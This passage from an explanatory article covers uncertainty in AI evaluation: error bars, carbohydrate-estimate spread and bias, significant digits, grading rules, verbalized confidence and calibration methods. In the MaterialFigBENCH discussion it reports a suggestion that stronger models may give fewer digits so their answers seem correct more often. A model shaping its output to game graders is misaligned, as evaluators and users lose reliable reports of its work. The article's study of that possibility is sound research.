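Anand also tested whether papers that disclose more make more reliable claims. Of 60 claimed improvements, 35 came from papers that named both the judge and the number of items, and 40% of these exceeded MT-Bench's minimum detectable difference, compared with 24% of the other 25. Anand takes this as a sign that disclosure and reliability go together, but with so few claims, the 16-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 23 points and could easily be due to chance.

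Developers' announcements vary as well. According to Arawjo, Google DeepMind used "±" with a standard error when reporting the accuracy of a multi-agent mathematics system. Anthropic labelled the bars on recent benchmark results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", so readers can't tell whether they show standard errors or confidence intervals. If the label means Anthropic resampled the model's repeated answers to each problem, the bars suit benchmark accuracy but are too narrow for generalized accuracy.

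Scale AI, which publishes leaderboards, prints a "±" after its averages and calls it only a "range". Arawjo found only one report that used 95% intervals as error bars, METR's report on time horizons. METR labels the bars clearly but draws them so faintly that they are easy to miss.

### A reporting template

JCGM advises laboratories to err on the side of giving too much information. A report should explain the calculation well enough for someone else to repeat it. The template below applies this advice to the worked example. It uses the earlier uncertainty budget, which also covers prompt wording and errors in the answer key.

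| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Measurand | Generalized accuracy: the model's expected share of correct answers on questions like these, under any reasonable prompt, with the stated model version, temperature and provider |
| Items | All 198 questions, none excluded, treated as independent |
| Runs | One run per question, with one prompt |
| Value | 173/198 = 87.4% |
| Uncertainty | Standard uncertainty u = 3.0 points; expanded uncertainty U = 5.9 points |
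| Coverage factor | k = 2, for a level of confidence of about 95% |
| Method | Square root of the sum of squares of three contributions: items and run, 2.4 points (Type A, from the formula for a proportion); prompt wording, 1.5 points (Type A, from earlier tests); answer-key errors, 1.0 point (Type B, from an audit) |
| Omitted sources | Possible presence of the questions in the training data; non-random selection of the questions |

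The expanded uncertainty is 5.9 rather than 6.0 because the evaluator doubled the unrounded figure of 2.97, not the rounded 3.0. The "Omitted sources" field is the easiest to leave blank and the hardest for an outsider to reconstruct. It should list anything that could shift the score but has no figure in the uncertainty budget, so that readers don't assume the error bar covers everything.

A leaderboard or press release has room for only a short version, such as "87% ± 6 points (k = 2, 198 questions, one run)", with a link to the full table. The developer should also publish the mark for each question. By JCGM's test, a good report lets someone update the result if new information appears. With the individual marks, anyone who finds a wrong entry in the answer key can correct the score and recalculate its uncertainty.

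## Measuring the spread and bias of a model's numerical answers

The methods for checking a test score also work on the quantities that models give their users, such as the carbohydrate in a meal. An evaluator can treat the model as a measuring instrument, asking the same question many times to see how much the answers vary and comparing them with a trusted reference value to measure their bias.

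### One photograph, 500 answers

Many people with diabetes estimate the carbohydrate in a meal to decide how much insulin to take, and too much insulin can lower their blood sugar dangerously. Some apps now let an AI model make the estimate from a photograph. Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times* describes an April 2026 test of such estimates. Tim Street, who runs the site, sent each of 13 photographs of real meals to each of four models over 500 times, for a total of 26,904 queries. He used the same prompt every time, adapted from an open-source insulin delivery system, and the lowest randomness setting each model offered.

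The table gives the spread as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The ranges are based on one unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate, as in the study.

| Model | Median variation across photographs | Widest range for one photograph | Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | Correlation of confidence with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 136 g | 0.80 | −0.01 |
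| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 166 g | 0.78 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 162 g | 0.91 | −0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | 429 g | 0.91 | −0.14 |

For a 50 g meal, a variation of 2.4% is a standard deviation of 1.2 g, and 11.0% is 5.5 g. An app's user normally gets only one answer, so the relevant measure is the standard deviation of a single answer, not the smaller uncertainty of an average. With a standard deviation of 5.5 g, the decimal in "47.3 g" is noise and the 7 is doubtful.

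Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates for a photograph of paella had the widest range, from 55 g to 484 g. The difference corresponds to 42.9 units of insulin, which could be fatal. A range depends only on the two most extreme answers and tends to grow with the number of queries, so it is a poor guide to a typical answer. But it shows that a dangerous answer is possible, which a median variation of 11.0% would not suggest.

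Diabettech advises users to ask the same question three to five times and look at the spread. This will expose a model whose answers vary widely, but a standard deviation estimated from five answers is uncertain by about 35%. Five answers are also unlikely to include a rare error. If one answer in a hundred is wildly wrong, the chance of seeing one in five queries is only 5%.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can measure the spread of its answers even when the correct answer is unknown. Diabettech's *Almost AGI?* mentions an app that uses AI to advise on settings for automated insulin systems. Fifty runs produced 18 different pairs of safety limits, and the app accepted them all.

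### Why repetition isn't enough

One of the 13 photographs showed a cheese sandwich made with two slices of bread. The packet gave 20 g of carbohydrate per slice, and cheese has almost none, so the reference value was 40 g. Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated about 28 g in 510 queries, and its estimates varied by only 0.3%. Both Gemini models also averaged about 28 g, while GPT-5.4 averaged 74 g.

Claude's standard deviation was about 0.08 g, and its error was 12 g, more than a hundred times as large. An evaluator who averaged the 510 answers and counted only their scatter would get an expanded uncertainty of 0.007 g (k = 2). That would seem to justify reporting the result to three decimal places, although its first digit is wrong. The packet's figure may also be inexact, but if the true value were 10% lower, at 36 g, two thirds of the error would remain.

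The GUM says to correct a known bias, but the right correction for one food can be wrong for another. Although all four models overestimated carbohydrate on average, subtracting Claude's average overestimate from its answer for the sandwich would make that answer worse.

Other studies find biases that depend on what the model or app is measuring. In *Comparative accuracy of automated carbohydrate estimation using NutriDish and ChatGPT-5*, ChatGPT-5's carbohydrate estimates for 150 foods averaged 38.0 g, compared with 35.2 g according to dietitians. That average is only 8% too high, but large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. The medical information service epocrates reports a test of four calorie-counting apps on meals from a research kitchen that weighed ingredients to 0.1 g. The meals averaged 918 calories, and the apps underestimated them by about 250 to 345 calories,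 or 27% to 38%.

A model can give consistent but wrong answers because it misidentifies the food in the same way each time. Claude called a Bakewell tart a "Linzer torte" in all 510 queries. Diabettech found identification errors in eight of the 13 photographs, though some make little difference to the carbohydrate estimate.

Only five photographs had strong reference values, from packet labels or weighed portions. On those five, none of Claude's answers would have caused an insulin error of more than 2 units, compared with 37% of GPT-5.4's. So Claude's answers were the safest of the four models' for these meals, even though its sandwich estimate was badly wrong.

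People are also unreliable at this task. *Prompt Engineering and Model Selection for LLM-Based Nutritional Estimation from Food Images* cites a study in which agreement among nutritionists was as low as 0.14 before training, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper treats the consistency of Claude Sonnet's estimates as an advantage over people. Consistency does help with tracking changes in a diet, because a constant bias largely cancels out. But insulin doses depend on the actual amount, so a consistent error of 12 g is still a problem.

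### Confidence scores that barely track accuracy

The models also had to give a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each food. As the table shows, the scores had almost no relationship with accuracy. Claude's estimates were off by 17.3 g on average when its confidence was above 0.85, and by 9.1 g when its confidence was lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave scores above 0.9 for 86% of the foods.

These correlations are less certain than the number of queries suggests, because all 26,904 queries concern only 13 meals. If each meal counts as one independent case, a correlation near zero has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.55, so reporting the correlations to two decimal places is spuriously precise. The scores were clearly a poor guide for these meals, but the study cannot rule out a moderate relationship across foods in general.

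### Two photographs of the same meal

Repeated estimates from one photograph don't capture the variation that comes from taking another photograph of the same meal. Wang, Lane and Waki (2026), in *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, measured both kinds of variation. They used 20 pairs of photographs, with each pair showing the same meal. Ten pairs differed in camera angle and ten in the arrangement of the dishes. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each estimated the nutrients in every photograph 60 times.

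If Y_A and Y_B are single answers about the two photographs, with long-run averages μ_A and μ_B, the expected squared difference between the answers is

E[(Y_A − Y_B)²] = (μ_A − μ_B)² + Var(Y_A) + Var(Y_B)

The first term comes from the change of photograph and the other two from the randomness of the answers. Suppose the averages are 50 g and 56 g, and the answers about each photograph have a standard deviation of 4 g. The total is 36 + 16 + 16 = 68, so two single answers typically differ by √68 ≈ 8.2 g. Averaging 60 answers per photograph reduces the last two terms to nearly zero, but the averages still differ by 6 g, and only using more photographs can reduce that part.

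GPT-5.1's estimates varied more overall than those of the older GPT-4o, mainly because they changed more from one photograph to the other. Repeated answers to the same photograph varied by a similar amount for both models. An upgrade can therefore make an app's answers less stable, and a developer who only resubmits the same photograph won't notice. Energy estimates varied least in relative terms. Wang and colleagues suggest that salt and fibre estimates vary more because a photograph shows little evidence of either.

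They did not compare the estimates with true values, so a full uncertainty budget needs a separate test for bias. Suppose an evaluator has corrected the average bias and finds these standard deviations for meals of about 50 g:

| Contribution | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Repeated answers about one photograph | 2 g |
| Different photographs of one meal | 4 g |
| Bias that differs from food to food | 9 g |
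| Combined, by the sum of squares | 10 g |

The app should then report 50 ± 20 g (k = 2). Eliminating all randomness from the answers would reduce the combined uncertainty by only 0.2 g.

### Copied, computed and estimated numbers

How many digits an answer should have depends on whether the model copied the number from a source, computed it from other numbers or estimated it.

| Origin | What limits the digits | How to check |
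|---|---|---|
| Copied | The uncertainty of the figure in the source | Compare the answer with the source |
| Computed | The uncertainty of the inputs | Carry the input uncertainties through the calculation |
| Estimated | The spread and bias of the model's estimates | Repeat the question and test similar questions with known answers |

A copied number should keep the source's digits or round them correctly, and it inherits the source's uncertainty. Models sometimes alter figures they were given. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), which proposes a way to check numbers against their source, cites a case where a model "corrected" a drug dosage to a different value. It also gives the example of a model that puts the Philippines' 2024 economic growth at 6% when the official figure was 5.7%. This second case is less clear because 5.7% rounds to 6%, so a checker needs a rounding rule to determine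 whether the answer is wrong.

In a calculation, the inputs limit how many digits are meaningful. Take the greatest load that a metal rod can bear, which is its strength multiplied by its cross-sectional area. For a strength of 450 N/mm² and a diameter of 12.8 mm, the area is 128.7 mm² and the product is 57,915 N. The area depends on the square of the diameter, so the diameter's relative uncertainty counts twice:

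(u(load)/load)² = (u(strength)/strength)² + (2u(diameter)/diameter)²

If the strength is rounded to the nearest 10 N/mm² and the diameter to the nearest 0.1 mm, the standard uncertainties are 5/√3 = 2.9 N/mm² and 0.05/√3 = 0.029 mm. The load then has a relative uncertainty of 0.78%, or 0.45 kN. The result is 57.9 ± 0.9 kN (k = 2), so the last two digits of 57,915 N contain no information about the rod.

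An estimate has no source or formula to limit its digits, and they may come from habit. *One Size Fits None* (2026) asked models to recommend how to divide an investment portfolio. Without web search, 89% to 100% of their percentages were multiples of 5, compared with 20% if every whole number were equally likely. The paper treats this as a bias, but 25% is a better way to state a rough judgement than 23%. For the GPT-5.4 models, web search lowered the share of multiples of 5 from 89–97% to 63–69%. The less rounded percentages are better only if the search provided a reason to prefer 23% to 25%, although they look more informed either way.

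*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions avoid round numbers when free to choose any number, while models without that training do not. An unrounded answer therefore doesn't prove that the model worked it out.

*Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) tested six open models on calculations whose correct answers used all ten digits equally often. The models wrote small digits too often, and the first wrong digit in an answer was especially likely to be small. Small digits are also more common in the text that such models learn from, so the surplus digits of an answer may reflect the training text more than the quantity itself.

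Many answers mix all three origins. To find the carbohydrate in a bowl of rice, a model might estimate the portion at 180 g, recall that cooked rice is 28% carbohydrate, and multiply to get 50.4 g. The decimal comes only from the multiplication, and if the portion could easily be 20% larger or smaller, so could the result.

### How models handle significant digits

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In one winning task, with 20,897 examples, models had to round numbers to a given number of significant digits. For example, the options for rounding 93786.33378597 to two significant digits were 94000 and 93786.33. The second option is rounded to two decimal places instead, so it has five surplus digits.

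The smallest models guessed at random. Most of the larger ones scored well below chance because they consistently rounded to decimal places. Google's PaLM models also got worse as size increased, but the largest one recovered. Including solved examples in the prompt made results worse. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the larger models had learned an easier, similar task before the one in the question. These models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

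*EngTrace* (2025) gives some evidence that newer models still make some rounding errors when the question states the rounding rule. Seventeen of its engineering question templates prescribe how to round the answer, for example to a whole number of units. If the benchmark accepted any value within the tolerance, whatever its digits, 136 answers would get higher marks and about 4% of the pairs of models would change order. The 136 answers are few compared with the 22,635 numeric answers that the benchmark accepted overall, but most of those accepted answers came from templates without a rounding rule.

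Without an explicit rule, some newer models give fewer digits than older ones. *MaterialFigBENCH* (Yoshitake, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI models on 137 university materials science problems that depend on a figure, including the metal rod problem. Through the programming interface, GPT-4o typically answered that problem with 57,915 N. GPT-o1 and GPT-5 answered with two digits, such as 58 kN, although they used more during the calculation. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5's automatic mode gave three digits, while GPT-o1 and GPT-5's thinking mode gave two.

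The expert who marked the answers accepted 57,915 N, because it rounds correctly to three digits, and rejected 58 kN. GPT-4o was therefore marked right on all ten attempts and GPT-5 wrong on all eight. Yoshitake and colleagues see this as a weakness of the stronger models, which may be giving fewer digits so that their answers seem correct more often.

The final zero in 450 may be only a placeholder, in which case the usual classroom rule allows just two significant digits. Rounding to 58 kN moves the result by about a fifth of its standard uncertainty, so the rejected answer is a sound statement of the load. The criticism is fairer when the inputs support a third digit or when someone will use the answer in a further calculation. The evidence is also limited to a handful of problems and one company's models.

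### How grading rewards surplus digits

The rod problem shows how a marker can unintentionally favour surplus digits. The marker can round a long answer to match the key but can't recover digits that a short answer leaves out, so a model that always prints too many digits is less likely to be marked wrong than one that rounds sensibly.

Automatic graders can be stricter still. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis, instructs its grader to mark 0.12 wrong when the key is 0.125, unless the key states a tolerance. Yet the laboratory rule of rounding halves to the even digit gives 0.12 when 0.125 is rounded to two decimals. The grader must also accept 25.76 for 25.7600, which ignores the extra precision that the zeros imply.

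*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, dropped its rule that an answer must match the key to the last significant figure and gave each numeric question its own accepted range. For the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the key is 2,111,578 and the range is about 5% either way. One example answer gives 2,111,532 as "the exact number". The table compares the effects of these rules.

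| Grading rule | Answer with surplus or wrong final digits | Rounded answer |
|---|---|---|
| *SimpleQA Verified*, old rule | 2,111,532: wrong | 2.1 million: wrong |
| *SimpleQA Verified*, new rule | 2,111,532: right | 2.1 million: right |
| *MaterialFigBENCH*, rod problem | 57,915 N: right | 58 kN: wrong |
| *LongDS-Bench*, no stated tolerance | 25.7600 for 25.76: right | 0.12 for 0.125: wrong |

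The new *SimpleQA Verified* rule doesn't penalize sound rounding, but it gives the false "exact number" the same credit as "2.1 million". No rule in the table gives the rounded answer a higher score.

AI judges sometimes mark answers down for extra digits instead. In one of Yeadon and colleagues' questions, the correct answer was that a 100.0-metre pitch is 9.4 yards longer than a 100.0-yard one. All five AI markers gave no marks to an answer of 9.361 yards, which the human markers accepted. The AI markers did not have the official solution, but when they were given it, the total number of correct answers that all five rejected rose from nine to twelve.

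Such grading may also influence how models write numbers, because developers use automatic checkers to reward correct answers during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. These were usually rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation, so the figure doesn't show how often rounding was the cause. But a checker that accepts only the answer key's digits rewards a model for printing them, whether or not the question supports that precision.

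### Setting a fair tolerance

Counts need exact matching, while measured quantities need a tolerance based on their uncertainty. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested a checker that allows a relative error of 0.01%. The checker accepts 10,001 when the exact answer is 10,000, which is reasonable for a measured length but wrong for a count. It rejects 9,000 when the answer is 9,001, although the difference is also 1.

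*MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, bases its tolerances on rounding error. It finds how much rounding the inputs changes the answers, takes a value that covers 99% of the items, and adds the effect of rounding the final answer. It then sets the tolerance to the smallest of 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% that covers the total. Most types of question get 1%, but one type that asks for four significant digits gets 0.5%.

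Even a carefully chosen tolerance can hide mistakes in the method. In one type of calibration question, checking only the final answer never caught a model leaving out either of two small correction factors. Graders need to check the steps as well to catch such mistakes.

Accepting ranges creates another loophole. *MaterialFigBENCH* counts a model's range as correct if it overlaps the correct range, so when the correct range is 250 to 275, "0 to 1,000" is accepted as well as "270 to 300". A fair rule has to reward a range for being narrow as well as for covering the correct values.

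### Counting surplus digits

No published study appears to directly count the surplus digits in models' answers, meaning digits that the question doesn't support. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) comes closest. It calculates roughly what fraction of an answer's significant digits are correct before the first error. However, it tests arithmetic on exact inputs with up to 15 significant digits, where every digit of the correct answer is meaningful, so it measures wrong digits rather than surplus ones.

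An evaluator could count surplus digits by rounding each answer's uncertainty to two significant digits and counting the answer's digits beyond the last place of the rounded uncertainty. With the budget of 10 g above, "47.3 g" has one surplus digit. This count is lenient because it allows digits that make sense only next to a stated error bar.

The uncertainty must include bias. Based on repeatability alone, Claude's sandwich estimate could have three decimal places without any surplus digits, although it was 12 g too low. A proper count of surplus digits therefore needs enough questions with known answers to show how the bias varies. Diabettech offers its full set of answers on request, so a researcher could make a first count for the five meals with strong reference values without querying a model again.

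## How a model should state its own uncertainty

Extra digits do less harm when an answer also states how far off it may be. The simplest way to get this estimate is to ask the model how sure it is. Its numerical answer, called verbalized confidence, has limited resolution, like any other measurement.

### How many levels of confidence models use

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, gave six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model had to state its confidence in its answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

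| Model | Distinct values used | Most frequent value | Share of answers with that value | Share with the three most frequent values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 28 | 90 | 36% | 78% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 24 | 90 | 39% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | 95 | 42% | 85% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19 | 95 | 51% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 100 | 68% | 92% |
| Qwen3-30B | 15 | 100 | 56% | 90% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 more often than any other value. Those answers were correct 79% of the time, and its accuracy on all the questions was 78%, so a confidence of 100 was almost no help in predicting whether an answer was correct.

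This is hard to reconcile with another figure in the paper. Dai and Wang report a 79% chance that Gemini gave a randomly chosen correct answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Given the shares above, that chance could be at most about 60%, unless the model behaved very differently on the three sets of questions. The paper's finer comparisons therefore need some caution.

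Dai and Wang repeated the experiment with shorter confidence scales. They measured how well each model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to how well the model did the task, with 1 as the ideal score. All six models, and a seventh added as a check, did best on a scale from 0 to 20. GPT-5.2 scored 0.95 on that scale and 0.92 on the usual one, and the other models gained between 0.05 and 0.08. Every model did worst on a scale from 0 to 5.

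A scale from 0 to 20 has 21 levels, the same number as the multiples of 5 from 0 to 100. On the 0 to 100 scale, 89% to 97% of the models' values were multiples of 5, so switching to the 0 to 20 scale mostly removes levels that the models seldom use. On a scale from 0 to 73, multiples of 5 still made up 71% to 83% of the values.

Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, found even coarser steps in models' confidence ratings for translations. They asked two older open models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, to rate their confidence in each translated word from 0 to 1. Every rating was a multiple of 0.1, so the models used at most 11 levels, and 97% of Aya23's word ratings were multiples of 0.2.

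Models can state probabilities in finer steps when a question gives them something to calculate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models to estimate a person's age at death from their sex and minimum age, and to give the probability that the estimate was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers could check these probabilities against official life tables. Multiples of 5% made up 91% of the probabilities from ordinary chat models and 61% of those from reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the share was 18%, about what it would be if every whole percentage were equally likely.

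Finer steps did not make the probabilities accurate. Across all the models, the average stated chance of being within one year of the correct answer was 34%, but the true chance was 10%. The models were underconfident about being within 20 years, with an average stated chance of 81% and a true chance of 92%. Stated confidence changed too little as the task became harder, a pattern psychologists also find in people.

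### What "I am 95% sure" conveys

A stated confidence of 95% usually doesn't distinguish 95% from 93%, because most models hardly ever use 93%. The stated figure can also be higher than the model's actual accuracy. In Dai and Wang's test, GPT-5.2 was correct on 85% of the answers to which it assigned 95% confidence. That rate comes from roughly 1,300 answers, so its margin of error is about 2 points. A developer could therefore show users "about 85%" instead of 95%, but the correction would hold only for questions similar to those in the test.

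A model's stated confidence can roughly rank its answers, since answers with high confidence are more often right than answers with low confidence. But a user who reads "95% sure" may be learning mainly that the model would stand by its answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered questions, rated their confidence, and later chose whether to show each answer to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". In four models without a reasoning step, the ratings usually predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was correct, and the pattern also appeared in four reasoning models.

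A model's confidence in an estimated quantity has to refer to a range to have a clear meaning. If a chatbot gives a city's population as 4,763,218 and adds "95% sure", the exact figure is almost certainly wrong, and the reader can't tell from the 95% how close it is.

### Asking for a range

Asking for a range takes one more sentence in the prompt, and some models give a range without being asked. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked GPT-5.1 for Montréal's population in 2027, and it gave 4.76 million with a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. It also specified that this was the metropolitan area and gave a separate estimate for the city proper, which is good practice in defining the quantity being estimated. But it did not state how likely the true figure was to fall in the range.

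Three recent tests compared the stated level of confidence with how often models' ranges contained the true value.

| Test | Questions | Stated level | Ranges that contained the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 1,000 forecasts, with access to news articles | 90% | 62% to 79%, depending on the model |
| Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident* | Rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania | 99% | About 65% on average |
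| *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) | Estimates on several subjects, including health statistics | 95% | 44% at most |

The models' ranges were too narrow in every test, but stating a confidence level in the prompt helps. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for a 90% range instead of just a range, the share that contained the truth rose from 68% to 75% for GPT-5.4 and from 67% to 74% for Claude Opus 4.6. Asking for a higher level helps less reliably. In Epstein and colleagues' test, GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the truth 63% of the time at a requested 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. That is a small, old model, but newer ones also widened their ranges too little when Qin and Andriushchenko asked for more confidence. Most models did worse on large quantities, with ranges that contained the truth more than 80% of the time for values from 1 to 10 but less than 65% of the time for values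 above 100,000.

A developer can correct the ranges with conformal prediction, a method that needs questions with known answers. For each question, the developer calculates

s = max(L − y, y − U)

where L and U are the ends of the model's range (U here is not the expanded uncertainty) and y is the true value. The result is positive if the truth lies outside the range and negative if it lies inside. The developer sorts the n results from smallest to largest and takes the one in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, for a 90% range. With 99 questions, this is the 90th. Moving both ends of every new range outward by that amount makes the ranges contain the truth at least 90% of the time on average, provided that the new questions resemble the old ones. If the quantities differ greatly in size, the developer should use logarithms, so that the correction multiplies and divides instead of adding and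 subtracting. Epstein and colleagues restored nearly the stated level for every model they corrected in this way.

Users without such a set of questions can only widen the range by a rough factor. If errors followed a bell curve, the 90% ranges in Qin and Andriushchenko's test would need to be 1.3 to 1.9 times as wide. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* found that its ranges typically needed to be 2 to 5 times as wide. Doubling the width is therefore a reasonable start but may not be enough.

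Even badly calibrated estimates can be useful when little other information is available. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked six leading models for full probability distributions of real-world quantities. The distributions were about as useful as five observations drawn from the data, so they would help someone with no data but add very little to a few hundred records.

### Repeated answers

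Asking a model the same question ten times costs ten times as much as asking once, but it needs no access to the model's internals. According to *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026), answers tend to cluster when they have good support in the training data and scatter when the model is guessing, so a wide spread is a useful warning that an answer may be a guess.

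A narrow spread is much weaker evidence, because all the answers share the model's mistakes, as with the sandwich in the carbohydrate study. The problem also occurs in tasks without photographs. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) found that when a model's most common answer to a question was wrong, its wrong answers often converged on a single value, and more so in larger models. Repeating a question may therefore reveal less about errors as models grow.

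Users may mistake agreement among a model's answers for accuracy. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed 19 people either one or ten answers from GPT-4 to the same question. Trust ratings did not differ significantly, which is unsurprising with so few people, but in interviews some participants treated agreement among the ten answers as a sign of accuracy. One question was a logic puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother. Eight of the ten answers began by naming Keira, although the puzzle states that she is the oldest in her family.

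Another method uses less computation by estimating the spread of the model's answers from its internal activity. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) trained a small program to do this, and the program's 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's sampled answers. The method requires access to the model's internals, and it has the same limitation, since it predicts the model's other answers and not the true value.

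### Training a model to express uncertainty

Developers can also train a model to say how much its answers vary. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), Eikema, Ilia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and measured how often the other samples were consistent with each one. They then added a matching phrase to each answer, such as "likely" for 55% to 70% consistency, and trained the model on these answers. The trained model can indicate the variation in a single answer.

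Training raised one model's faithfulness score from 0.52 to 0.78, where 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to the spread of the model's answers and 1 means a perfect match. Asking the original model to express uncertainty raised its score only to 0.58. Preparing the data took 15 hours, and training took about 2.5 hours on one high-end processor. The training also lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Because the score compares the wording with the model's own spread, a model that always gives the same wrong answer would learn to call it certain.

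Training against known answers avoids this problem. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) rewards a model for correct answers and for a good Brier score, which is the squared distance between the stated probability q and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q = p. Overstating or understating confidence therefore costs the model reward on average. A wrong answer at 95% incurs a penalty of 0.90, compared with 0.36 at 60%.

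The interval score does the same for ranges. For a 90% range, the penalty is the width of the range, plus 20 times the distance from the range to the true value if it falls outside. If the true value is 10, the range 5 to 9 gets a penalty of 4 + 20 = 24, the range 4 to 11 gets 7, and the range 0 to 100 gets 100. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest a logarithmic version as a training reward, but they have not tried it.

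### Words such as "likely"

A model can express uncertainty in words without extra queries, and those words can carry more information than a stated percentage. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on difficult multiple-choice questions and used a second model to convert the hedging words in each answer into a number. These numbers generally matched the models' accuracy better than the percentages the models stated, and they separated right from wrong answers better. In Marashian and colleagues' translation study, replacing numbers with six labels, from "very uncertain" to "very certain", cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by more than half when the models rated whole words.

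In both studies a fixed procedure turned the words into numbers, but people interpret the words very differently. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people use and understand "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%. Models and readers can also differ. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% while a reader takes it to mean about 65%. The models' probabilities also shifted when the prompt changed from English to Chinese, and often became more rigid when "he" changed to "she".

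A model should print a number beside a word such as "likely", as in "likely (about 65%)", and match words to numbers the same way throughout. This removes most of the ambiguity and keeps the word for readers who want a quick impression.

### Checking copied figures

When a model copies a figure, checking it against the source is more useful than giving a confidence rating. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, from the World Bank, describes a protocol that automates this check. A database supplies each figure with an identifier, a unit and a date. The model attaches the identifier to the number in its answer, and a separate program compares that number with the database figure before the user sees it. The program adds a verification mark only if they match. Because the mark comes from the program, the model can't fake it by writing "verified".

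The developer or the data provider decides what counts as a match. A drug dose may have to be identical, while economic growth may be rounded, and a rule can allow a margin if the answer includes a word such as "about". The rounding rule has a loophole because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. If the official growth rate is 5.7% and the rule allows whole numbers, an answer of 6.4% passes because both round to 6. A safer rule would round only the source's figure and require the answer to give exactly that rounded figure.

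The check is fast, but it requires a structured database and a model that reliably attaches the identifiers. If the model omits an identifier, even a correct number gets no mark. A marked number can still be wrong if the source is wrong, and the mark doesn't show the source's uncertainty.

### A procedure, with a pot of paint

Suppose someone asks a decorating app how much paint they need for two coats on the walls of a living room. The room is 5 m by 4 m and 2.4 m high, and the app's model answers "6.53 litres". The developer could improve this answer in five steps.

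1. Identify where each number came from. The wall area of 43.2 m² is computed from the user's measurements. The model copied the coverage, 12 m² per litre, from the paint's data sheet, so a program can check it. It estimated the doors and windows at 4 m². The answer is then 2 × (43.2 − 4)/12 = 6.53 litres.
2. Obtain a spread. Ten fresh answers have a standard deviation of 0.4 litres, because the estimate for the doors and windows varies. Averaging the answers would not reveal the size of the real windows, so the full 0.4 litres counts.
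3. Add known bias. In the developer's records of 50 rooms with measured doors and windows, people used 10% more paint than the formula predicted, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between rooms. The corrected estimate is 7.2 litres. This adds a second uncertainty of 0.65 litres, and the first grows by 10% to 0.44.
4. Round to match. The combined standard uncertainty is √(0.44² + 0.65²) = 0.79 litres, so the result is 7.2 ± 1.6 litres (k = 2).
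5. State a range and its basis: "About 7 litres, and probably between 5.5 and 9. This assumes two coats and 4 m² of doors and windows, which is a guess."

The records in step 3 must come from rooms with measured windows. Otherwise their variation would already include the errors in the window estimates, and the developer would count those errors twice.

A user without such records can still ask the model where its numbers came from, request a 90% range and repeat the question a few times. If the answers spread more widely than the range, the range is too narrow. An outside check, such as how much paint the last room took, can also catch errors that repetition misses.

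### Do ranges make answers less useful?

When someone asks how much paint to buy, a good answer starts with the best single estimate, because "between 5.5 and 9 litres" may look like a refusal to answer. The range then helps the user decide how many tins to buy. If the paint comes in 2.5-litre tins, a user told "6.53 litres" would expect three tins to leave almost a litre to spare. With the corrected estimate and its uncertainty, there is about a one-in-three chance that three tins won't be enough. The user can buy a fourth and return it unopened, or check that the shop will still have the same colour next week.

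Ranges also cost little trust in the experiments on official statistics and sports forecasts, though nobody has yet confirmed this for chatbots.

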